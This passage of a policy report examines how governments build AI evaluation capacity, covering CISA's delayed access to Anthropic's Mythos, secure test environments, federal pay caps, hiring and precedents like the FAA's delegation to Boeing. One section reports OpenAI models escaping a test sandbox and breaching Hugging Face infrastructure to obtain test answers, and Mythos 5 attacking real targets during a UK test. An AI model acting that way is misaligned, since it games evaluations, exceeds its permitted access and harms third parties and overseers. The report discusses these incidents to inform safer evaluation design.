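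Developers have reason to doubt that a government would keep model weights secure. On 19 May 2026, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to CISA, the US cyber defence agency, about reports that it had left credentials for "highly privileged" accounts on Amazon's government cloud exposed on the public code site GitHub. The credentials were in a repository connected to the contractor Nightwing, according to reporting by the journalist Brian Krebs that GovExec (2026) summarised. Nobody has suggested that the accounts held model weights, but if they had, FedRAMP's approval of the cloud service would have done little to protect the weights from someone with the credentials.

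Classified networks have weaknesses too. Mythos reportedly found flaws in classified US systems during a government test (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). These failures show that a second copy held by the government adds a real risk, but not that it would be less safe than the original, since developers can also suffer thefts.

### Why CISA waited for Mythos

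CISA protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps operators of power grids, water systems and other essential services, so it had an obvious use for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic briefed CISA on the model around its launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). But CISA got full access only about a week before 17 June, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). That was about nine weeks after the announcement and roughly when Anthropic released Mythos 5.

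There is little evidence that authorisation to operate or FedRAMP caused the delay. No press account that gives a cause for the delay mentions an unfinished security approval. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model and that Commerce's testing centre, then called CAISI, had reportedly been testing it. Both had to follow federal security rules. However, the NSA follows a separate set for its most sensitive systems, and a small test needs less approval than a scan of live government networks. Authorisation could still have slowed CISA without public notice, since agencies rarely announce pending approvals.

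Anthropic's choices partly explain why CISA lacked access to the model in the first two weeks. The company decided against a public release and gave the model to more than 40 companies and organisations, but not to CISA. It isn't known whether Anthropic refused a request from CISA, CISA never asked, or the White House had already discouraged both of them. Spokespeople for CISA and Anthropic declined to comment.

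A shortage of computing power is another possible reason for Anthropic to ration access. The White House cited computing power as well as security when it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint". In any case, adding one government agency would have needed far less computing power than adding 70 companies.

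The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous lethal weapons or surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to remove Anthropic's tools within six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026). In mid-April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told interested agencies and companies that officials wanted safeguards in place before "potentially releasing a modified version" of Mythos to agencies. A spokesperson for the White House budget office said the office wasn't giving agencies access to anything.

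Anthropic could still do business with civilian agencies while it fought the Pentagon in court, and the White House was negotiating terms for access, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By 29 April officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain label, Axios reported in another *Scoop* (2026). On 28 April Barbaccia said that no federal agency had deployed the model yet, according to CyberScoop (2026). His statement fits the reports about the NSA and CAISI only if he didn't count their use as deployment.

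The most direct account comes from Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), which drew on five anonymous sources. One said that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had imposed a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and was "arbitrarily" blocking agency technology chiefs. Another partly disagreed and said that the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases. The office didn't respond to a request for comment.

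The timing also fits this explanation, since access both grew and shrank with White House decisions. President Trump's executive order on frontier models, signed on 2 June, addressed agencies' access to advanced models. About a week later, a White House official said that CISA's access was "imminent", according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). CISA got the model within days. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

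Understaffing at CISA may have added to the delay. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had never replaced its chief AI officer. Those gaps would make it harder for CISA to press for access or prepare to use it. But they don't explain why technology chiefs at other agencies also said they were stuck.

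White House policy was therefore probably the main cause after the first two weeks. The record doesn't establish why CISA was missing from Anthropic's first list, and the evidence about the later weeks comes largely from unnamed officials. The case is also limited evidence about evaluators, because CISA wanted Mythos to defend networks and was reportedly scanning government code with it by July. CAISI, whose job was to test the model, seems to have had it within two weeks.

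### Strict approval and the cost of waiting

Several tests in 2026 suggest that an evaluator that skips security checks to save a month could cause the harm it exists to prevent. In one, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test. They used previously unknown flaws, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). In July, Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a UK AISI test.

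Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that in December, House Democrats signalled they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules in response to such hacks, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. If there were another escape from a government laboratory, the laboratory could lose developers' cooperation and lawmakers' support for much longer than any approval takes.

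However, a longer approval before the test might not have prevented either incident. UK AISI allowed internet access as a standard part of its hacking tests, so a reviewer who followed accepted practice might have approved it. The OpenAI models used flaws that nobody knew about. A tighter network, an alarm that goes off during the run and someone with the authority to stop it would have helped more. UK AISI made changes of this kind afterwards.

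Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face break-in, saying that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly shouldn't sell to federal agencies. In its new framework, FedRAMP tells providers to look for weaknesses continuously. Some companies object that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. That objection is easier to accept from a small supplier of office software than from a company whose service will hold a model trained to break into computers.

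Agencies are often weaker at monitoring systems and responding to incidents after approval than at the first approval. In June 2026, GAO made 12 recommendations on cloud security and told the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully carry out continuous monitoring and incident response (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). An agency can therefore take months to approve a system and then fail to monitor it enough.

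An evaluator would probably do better to get one strict approval for the test environment before any model arrives. The official could approve the environment's isolation, its single connection to the developer and the means of shutting everything down, then let testers change models and scaffolds inside it. Connecting to the open internet would need a new approval, as would testing a model that had escaped the isolation in an earlier test. This would keep the careful review but move it to before the four weeks leading up to a release. It wouldn't shorten clearances, so the institute would also have to start those long before it needed the people.

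### What classified tests hide

Moving a test onto a classified network solves some of these problems. The specialists can use intelligence about real attackers, and a hostile government can't read a report that explains which attacks work. But FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, so the usual approved cloud services don't help. The developer has to install the model on a classified system or the government has to build a protected connection to the model, and either can take longer than the test.

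Secrecy can also slow the repair of flaws that testers find. If testers find a jailbreak with a classified technique, they may not be able to explain the technique to the developer's engineers, some of whom are foreign nationals without clearances. Britain's institute could face the same barrier if American officials don't approve sharing. The testers can describe the unsafe output without revealing the technique, but the engineers may then fix only that example and leave the underlying weakness.

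The larger problem is that outsiders can't judge the test. If the NSA says that a model falls below the classified hacking standard under Executive Order 14409, readers can't tell whether the agency allowed 2 million tokens per attempt or 50 million, or whether the model refused half the tasks. The halt to CAISI's publications at about the same time removed a possible public comparison. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers in August criticised what they called the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures.

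The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint FFRDCs, non-profit laboratories under long-term government contract, to check the evaluation standards. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The laboratories don't take money from the developers they would assess, and many of their staff already work in secure facilities. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost but considers this manageable.

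The proposal would make it more likely that someone catches a technical error. It would do less for independence from the government, because the laboratories depend on Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. Congressional auditors with clearances would be better placed to criticise the NSA, though they would need technical help to repeat a test.

An agency could safely publish much of what readers need, including the number of attempts, the token limit, the access level and the rate of refusals, while keeping the tasks and attack methods secret. Reports of public testing often omit such details too, and most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined gave no token limit. But a reader can ask an open laboratory for the missing number, and another laboratory can repeat the test.

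## What pay and hiring data show

A government evaluator with contracts and approved computers still needs specialists who will accept its salaries. Most US federal salaries are capped at $197,200 in 2026. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, about the same, yet it has hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Low pay makes recruiting harder but not impossible. The American centre's bigger problems seem to be that it can fund few posts and that its jobs have become insecure.

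### How the law caps US federal pay

The General Schedule has 15 grades with ten steps each. Employees also get a locality payment that depends on where they work. In 2026 it adds between 17.06% and 46.34% to base pay, according to *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency.

The law then caps the total at level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior officials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the Dallas area, lists $197,200 for each of the last three steps of grade 15. The top step would pay about $209,000 without the cap. The cap costs employees more where locality payments are higher.

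NIST's pay bands are broader than General Schedule grades, which gives managers more freedom in setting starting salaries, but the bands are still subject to the cap. Nextgov's *NIST Expands Hiring Authorities for Top-Level Tech Talent* (2019) put the top of the range for NIST's Washington staff at $164,000 in 2018, about the same as the General Schedule's limit that year.

An evaluator can use several exceptions:

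| Route | Highest salary in 2026 | Who approves it | Posts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's critical technical experts | $292,300 | Commerce Secretary | 15 across NIST |
| Critical-position pay | $253,100, or more with written approval from OPM's director | OPM, after consulting the White House budget office | 800 across government |
| Senior scientific and senior-level posts | $228,000, or $209,600 without a certified appraisal system | OPM allots posts to agencies | Depends on the agency's allotment |
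| Special rates | $197,200 | OPM | Whole occupations or areas |
| Direct hiring | No change | OPM | No fixed limit in approved occupations |
| Staff loans | Can exceed the cap if the lender keeps paying the salary | The agency and the lender | No fixed limit |

NIST already has the most generous exception. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* allows the agency to pay up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional staff as much as the Vice President's official salary, which is 48% more than the General Schedule's cap. CAISI probably had about 30 people in July 2026, so 15 posts could have covered half of them, but the centre has to share the posts with the rest of NIST. Raising 15 people's pay from the cap to the maximum would also cost $1.4 million a year before benefits, nearly a tenth of CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget.

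NIST's power to make these appointments lapses in August 2027. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would establish the centre permanently in law and give it 15 such posts of its own. A Senate bill would extend NIST's existing power through 2035, according to congress.wiki's summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Fifteen posts are a lot for the present centre but would cover only 8% of the staff in IFP's $84 million version.

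Agencies have hardly used critical-position pay. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) reports that 65 posts in 15 agencies were authorised for it in 2025, but only 25 people received it. New rules in August 2026 raised the standard maximum from $228,000 to $253,100. They also let OPM's director approve higher salaries, which previously needed the President's signature.

In May 2026, President Trump approved this kind of pay for up to 400 people working on national security investments, at up to $400,000 each. That programme doesn't cover AI testing. If agencies filled all 400 posts and kept the earlier 65, the legal limit would still allow 335 more, so the centre could ask for some of those.

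Kupor (2026), in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, tells agencies requesting this higher pay to explain why other pay tools would fail and to support the proposed salary with market data. To go above $253,100, an agency also has to describe the qualifications of the person it wants to hire, who may already have an offer from a company while OPM decides. OPM reviews the extra pay every year, and if an agency cuts it, employees who were warned that this could happen generally can't appeal. A researcher thinking of leaving an AI company would have reason to treat part of the government salary as temporary.

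The other exceptions are smaller. IFP suggests senior scientific posts for CAISI's team leaders, but even the higher pay limit for those posts is only $30,800 above the General Schedule's cap of $197,200. Special rates can help an agency recruit junior engineers, but they have the same $197,200 cap.

Direct hiring shortens the selection process, but it doesn't raise pay, and new employees still have to pass background checks and wait for a start date. OPM allows direct hiring across government for certain AI jobs (Hinton, 2025, *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*). Nextgov reported in 2019 that NIST had extended its own version to all scientific and engineering jobs in its third pay band and above.

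Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres can lend staff to an agency. The two sides can share the cost, and the employee can stay on the lender's payroll. AI companies can't lend staff this way, although the Pentagon has a separate exchange programme with private firms. The National Science Foundation has long relied on such loans, and its inspector general calculated in 2013 that each borrowed scientist cost about $36,000 more a year than a federal employee would have. IFP considers loans a stopgap for CAISI.

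### Salary and equity

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, says federal pay tops out around $250,000. This is the 2025 limit of $250,600 on a General Schedule employee's combined salary and bonuses. NIST's 15 experts and people on critical-position pay can earn more.

The think tank compares federal pay with a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. That figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. The site's totals normally include shares, so they aren't directly comparable with a federal salary. The next table separates salary from shares and uses employers' own figures where possible. The European, METR and OpenAI figures date from 2025 or earlier, so current pay may be higher.

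| Employer | Salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| US General Schedule, top rate in 2026 | $197,200 | None |
| Federal ceiling given by the America First Policy Institute | $250,600, including bonuses | None |
| UK AISI, technical staff in 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) | None |
| EU AI Office, specialist contract staff | Roughly €4,000 to €9,000 a month before allowances | None |
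| METR, technical staff | Roughly $250,000 to $450,000 in advertisements | None |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 in a December 2025 advertisement | Offered on top of salary |

OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads the company's work on dangerous abilities, has a job similar to a senior one at an evaluator. The job pays a salary 2.8 times the General Schedule's cap and 1.9 times the most that NIST can pay its 15 experts. Equity can widen the gap much further. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, based on figures the company gave investors. A few large awards can raise such an average, and the shares may lose value, but no government employer offers anything similar.

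METR, a non-profit evaluator, pays salaries well above the federal pay cap without offering shares. A public institute therefore competes with non-profits as well as AI companies for people who want to work on safety.

Britain's AI Security Institute pays £145,000 at the top level of its Misuse Red Team, according to the *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement. This combines an ordinary civil service salary of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary, so it is worth about £21,600. The job is outside the pay framework for other government digital staff because it needs specialist knowledge of advanced AI.

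### What happened when financial regulators could pay more

Congress has lifted the pay cap for some agencies before. In 1989, during the savings and loan crisis, it let federal bank supervisors set salaries outside the General Schedule and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, did not get similar authority until 2002. Until then, its lawyers and accountants could earn more at a bank supervisor or on Wall Street.

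In 2001, GAO reported that more than 1,000 employees, about a third of the SEC's staff, had left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover among lawyers, accountants and examiners was 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate in comparable federal jobs. Many of those who left gave pay as a major reason.

The SEC began paying higher salaries in May 2002, and its turnover fell. Pay was probably one cause, but other changes around the same time make its effect hard to measure. The dot-com crash had left fewer private jobs for SEC staff, and turnover had already slipped from 17% in 1998. Congress also increased the SEC's budget sharply after the Enron accounting scandal.

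Higher pay didn't solve the SEC's slow hiring. The agency was struggling to fill new posts in 2003, so Congress passed another law that let it hire accountants, economists and examiners without the usual competitive process. GAO also found in 2013 that many SEC employees had low morale and distrusted their managers, despite the higher pay.

The case suggests that the American testing centre would keep more of its staff if it could pay more, but that it would also need to hire faster. The comparison has limits. Before 2002, SEC staff earned perhaps a quarter to 40% less than their counterparts at the bank supervisors, whereas an AI company can offer several times a federal salary. Bank supervisors can also fund higher salaries with fees from the banks they oversee. The centre has no such income, so without a larger budget, higher salaries would mean fewer staff.

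### Slow hiring and sudden dismissals

The US federal government took an average of about 100 days to hire an employee in fiscal 2023, compared with OPM's target of 80. Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart publishes its average hiring time or vacancy rate, so the best evidence comes from wider programmes.

The administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. According to the America First Policy Institute, it received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, or about 35 for each of the 1,000 places in its first cohort. Perhaps few of those people were qualified, but federal pay clearly didn't deter everyone.

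Getting recruits into their jobs took much longer. By May, the programme had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 60 were at work in June and 500 in mid-November, half the goal after 11 months. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said that the legal preference for veterans had also made hiring difficult.

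British departments have had trouble filling technical jobs too. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that around half of the digital and data roles the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. A government review published in January 2025 found that technical architects, who design large computer systems, earned about a third less in the public sector than in private companies. UK AISI's allowance partly addresses this problem.

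Dismissals and hiring freezes have made matters worse in the United States. In February 2025, news outlets reported that NIST might dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees. It dismissed 73 the next month. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, who have fewer protections against dismissal, so such cuts can remove the people an agency has just recruited for a new field like AI. The administration also froze most civilian hiring from January to October 2025, which limited the usefulness of any power to hire quickly.

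The cyber defence agency CISA lost a large share of its workforce to layoffs, buyouts and early retirements, then began filling 329 "mission-critical" posts in 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*. The Homeland Security secretary said CISA needed about 600 more employees. An expert with a secure company job might hesitate to join an agency with that record, even at a higher salary.

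### Tours of duty

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needed could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to "recruit high-talented people to come for tours of duty", FedScoop reported, and said this would require resources. These short periods of public service, often about two years, limit how much income a specialist gives up and can give government recent knowledge of how companies build models.

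However, short stays leave a post without a fully trained employee more of the time. Suppose a post stays empty for 100 days between employees, and each new person needs three months to learn the work. Someone fully trained then fills the post about 77% of the time with two-year tours, compared with 90% with five-year stays. An institute can reduce the lost time by hiring a replacement before the last person leaves, but it then pays two salaries for a while.

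A House bill would give people on federal technology fellowships a quicker route to permanent jobs, according to *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026). H.R. 9363 would let the centre exchange staff with similar institutes in other countries, such as UK AISI, and would require a yearly report on gaps in the centre's staffing.

### Is pay the main obstacle?

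UK AISI's record is the best evidence that an evaluator can hire technical staff without matching company pay. It has over 100 technical staff on salaries of at most about $195,000, while CAISI had perhaps a third as many people and almost the same maximum salary. The New York Times reported that many UK AISI employees had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Xander Davies, an American who studied at Harvard and now leads the red team, joined UK AISI instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

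The institute offers things that a larger salary can't easily replace. Its job advertisement promises access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power and freedom to publish. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. He opens his essay *Why I joined AISI* by arguing that coordination on AI is important and has too few people working on it.

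Nationality rules also help UK AISI recruit. It can hire technical staff from almost any country and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, while most US federal jobs are open only to citizens. Salaries are generally lower in Britain than in San Francisco, so £145,000 is more competitive in London than $195,000 would be in California.

But this doesn't show that pay is unimportant, because the Times met people who had accepted the institute's offer and couldn't count those who had refused. The British government nearly doubles the base salary of UK AISI's best-paid specialists, presumably because it doubted that they would come for £74,605. Pay increases may matter less once a specialist earns enough to live comfortably in London or Washington.

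Departures provide some counter-evidence. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The institute's careers page now lists Irving and Yarin Gal, who was research director, as former leaders. This evidence is hard to interpret because it doesn't establish that they left for more money.

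Leadership changes are even weaker evidence about pay. Founding director Oliver Ilott moved to a more senior job in the institute's parent department, and his interim replacement, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported in August 2026 that Henry de Zoete, a long-term government adviser, would become director. To judge whether pay drives people away, outsiders would need the institute's turnover by job and the reasons people gave for leaving.

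The American centre's budget limits its hiring more than the pay cap does. By IFP's cost figures, which include overheads, contracts and computing, $15 million pays for about 33 people at General Schedule rates, roughly the number the centre had. If Congress lifted the cap without adding money, the centre could hire better-paid specialists, but fewer of them. The cap would matter more if the centre's budget grew to $84 million, because it would then have to recruit many more experienced engineers than its 15 special posts could cover.

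The halt to the centre's publications in June 2026 also removed a nearly free way to attract researchers. Researchers often build their careers on published work, so an employer that keeps results secret may have to pay more to hire them. CAISI's loss of two directors in four months probably made it harder to present the centre as a good place to work.

### Moving between the tester and the tested

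The people best qualified to test a frontier model have often worked for the company that built it and may want to return. They know where to look for problems, but they may also own shares that would fall in value if a test delayed a release.

US law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, with some exceptions. An evaluator with shares in OpenAI would usually have to sell them or stay out of decisions about the company's models. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, and selling them can cost an evaluator far more in missed gains than taking a lower salary does. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The New York Times reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. An early investor's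 stake would have grown by less than that because Anthropic issued new shares in the meantime.

Excluding staff from tests over conflicts of interest is difficult for a small team. If two of the three engineers who can run a hacking test used to work for OpenAI and still own its shares, only one can test OpenAI's next model. UK AISI has more people to choose from.

Conflicts of interest are harder to police when they come from a possible future job than from a shareholding. Former US officials face limits on representing an employer before the government, but they can generally work for a company whose models they tested. An evaluator who hopes to be hired might avoid embarrassing the company, or might try to impress it by finding serious flaws.

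Research on the SEC is somewhat reassuring. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. Their results mostly fit the idea that lawyers seeking private jobs enforce the law aggressively to show their skill, although they found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Unlike a court case, a secret model test leaves no public record for future employers to examine, so an evaluator may get less credit for being thorough and run less risk of being caught going easy on a company.

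Borrowed and part-time staff can have closer ties to AI companies. The America First Policy Institute proposes a Tech Force Reserve whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. That could suit an office that needs help building software, but someone still employed by an AI company would have a direct conflict of interest when testing its models or a competitor's. Borrowing staff from non-profit evaluators is safer, though some of these organizations depend on developers for access or free tokens. The Senate bill that would extend NIST's hiring power includes security rules for temporary fellows from outside government.

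## How earlier agencies built, bought or delegated technical capacity

US agencies have tried three ways to make up for a shortage of specialists. The agency behind HealthCare.gov paid contractors to do the work, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of it to Boeing, which it oversees, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged drug companies fees to fund more staff. The first two agencies had too few people who could judge the work, and both cases ended badly. The FDA's fees paid for many more reviewers and faster reviews, but they came with deadlines negotiated with industry, and the rest of the agency shrank.

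### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the federal website where Americans buy health insurance if their state has no site of its own. It opened on 1 October 2013 and broke down almost immediately. The health department's inspector general interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors to find out why (HHS OIG, 2017).

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) awarded 55 of its 60 contracts for HealthCare.gov under agreements it already had, so slow purchasing was not the main problem. This quick route would suit an evaluator short of time, but it limited CMS's choice of contractors. Only 16 companies could bid to build the core of the system. Four did, and CMS found only CGI Federal's offer technically acceptable. Doubts about whether the Affordable Care Act would survive may also have discouraged bidders, and uncertain funding delayed some contracts.

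CMS then struggled to manage what it had bought. It described the work to CGI Federal in very broad terms and agreed to reimburse the company's costs plus a fixed fee, which gave the company less reason to control costs. Officials kept changing the requirements during the two-week periods in which CGI Federal was supposed to build and test each piece. Different officials gave contractors different answers to the same question. Few people at CMS or CGI Federal had worked with the type of database the system used.

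Turnover made this worse. Of 45 senior posts in the office responsible for the marketplace, 30 were vacant at some point between 2011 and 2015, and seven different people held one director-level job. A separate audit, summarised by Healthcare Dive, covered 20 contracts worth $605 million and found that CMS had missed some contractors' delays and let unauthorised costs build up.

More engineers alone might not have saved the HealthCare.gov launch. HHS OIG considers the lack of a clear leader the most serious failure. The White House's chief information officer had warned about the lack of a leader in late 2011. But an experienced technical manager inside CMS would have had a better chance of noticing that the project was failing.

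CMS got HealthCare.gov working for large numbers of users within two months of its launch. It brought in outside experts, had employees and contractors work as one team, and concentrated on the most urgent faults. About 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period. The purchasing rules did not change after the launch, so the quick recovery suggests they hadn't held the project back.

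HealthCare.gov's failure was obvious to everyone, but an AI evaluator that buys a bad test may see no clear sign that it doesn't work. CAISI would therefore need its own engineers to notice the problem.

### The US Digital Service and 18F

In 2014 the Obama administration tried to make this kind of rescue team permanent. The US Digital Service, in the White House budget office, sent small groups of engineers and designers to agencies with troubled projects. 18F, a unit at GSA, built software for agencies and helped them buy it. Both could hire outside the normal competitive process for terms of up to four years. Their pay stayed under the federal cap, but they attracted people from large technology companies.

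In 2016, GAO surveyed the customers who managed the two teams' projects, and both teams scored above four out of five for satisfaction. Those scores don't show that the projects worked better or cost less, and GAO told both teams to measure their results more carefully.

18F had more trouble with money and security. It was supposed to cover its costs by charging other agencies, but GSA's inspector general found in 2016 that it had lost more than $31 million since its launch, partly because its staff spent less than half their time on billable work. The next year, the inspector general reported that 18F had also used unapproved software and run systems without proper security authorisation. 18F had quickly hired people who were used to working fast, but the approvals they needed still took as long as before. An evaluator that charged other agencies for its tests could have the same financial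 problem, since much of its work is building tests that no customer has ordered.

Both teams lost their original role in 2025. In January President Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for his cost-cutting campaign. The service dismissed about 40 of its earlier staff in February, and another 21 resigned together later that month. GSA closed 18F on 1 March. The administration launched the US Tech Force nine months later.

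The administration could do this easily because no law required either team to exist. CAISSI is in a similar position, which is an argument for giving it a legal basis, as H.R. 9363 would. But a law wouldn't protect its budget or stop an administration from replacing its leaders.

### How the FAA delegated work to Boeing

CMS hired its own contractors, but the FAA let employees of aircraft makers check designs against its rules, a practice more than 50 years old. Regulators in other countries do this too, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best and no agency could employ enough specialists to check every part.

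Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it, and they dealt regularly with an FAA contact. That year it created a programme that let a whole company act for it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this worked at Boeing. Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 delegates, who remained on its payroll. Each delegate examined part of a design and decided whether it met the rules. The FAA was supposed to review this work according to risk, keep the most critical or novel items for itself, and issue the certificate. Boeing managers and advisers handled most contact between the delegates and the agency.

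The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers. That is one engineer for every 62 delegates, and only six of the engineers were senior. Other official counts of employees differ slightly, with little effect on the ratio. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 in 2020, and *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) gives 47.

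The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) for the 737 MAX in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

The delegated work included MCAS, new flight control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had first kept the review of MCAS's safety documents and then delegated it to Boeing. Boeing feared that calling MCAS a new function would bring closer scrutiny, and in 2013 a Boeing delegate approved describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

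Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but official reviews support its main points. The DOT inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA engineers struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing the delegates, and the arrangement didn't make the delegates independent enough.

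### Why more engineers might not have been enough

The FAA had too few engineers to oversee the work it had delegated. The international panel concluded that the FAA's specialists would probably have spotted the danger of MCAS if they had known the details. But the delegates who did know about problems often told only Boeing. In several cases they weren't required to tell the FAA, so hiring more people wouldn't have given the agency that information.

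Delegates also had reason to worry about their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. A former delegate told The Seattle Times that under the old system, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, a check that was gone under the new system.

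FAA managers sometimes ignored the experts they did have. According to a whistleblower report from the Senate Commerce Committee, an FAA engineer warned that the lithium-ion battery on another Boeing aircraft, the 787, could cause an uncontrolled fire without a fireproof enclosure. The FAA grounded the 787 after battery fires in 2013, then required changes that included a steel box of the kind the engineer had first proposed. In an FAA survey of safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One survey respondent wrote that dealing with Boeing felt like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff surveyed across the wider safety organisation replied, so the unhappiest may be overrepresented.

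Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that made it illegal to put undue pressure on delegates and required extensive changes to the programme, but results have been slow. In February 2024, a panel created by the law reported that Boeing's managers could still influence delegates' salaries and layoff rankings, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). That October, DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the agency's methods for catching faults in Boeing's factories were not effective.

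Relying on a developer's own safety tests is similar to this delegation, except that the developer's staff have no formal duty to the government. The METR team working inside Anthropic is in a better position than Boeing's delegates were, because its members don't work for the company they assess.

### Drug companies' fees

By the early 1990s the FDA had a long queue of new drugs to review because it lacked the money to hire enough reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for each application, each factory and each drug on the market. In return, the FDA agreed to meet performance goals that it worked out with industry, patient and consumer groups. Congress had to renew the arrangement every five years.

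GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) examined the first decade. The table shows the main changes.

| Measure | Before or early in the programme | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fees as a share of spending on reviews | 7% (1993) | Nearly 50% (2001) |
| Staff reviewing drugs and biological products | About 1,300 (1993) | About 2,300 (2001) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
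| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| Staff on the FDA's other work | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |

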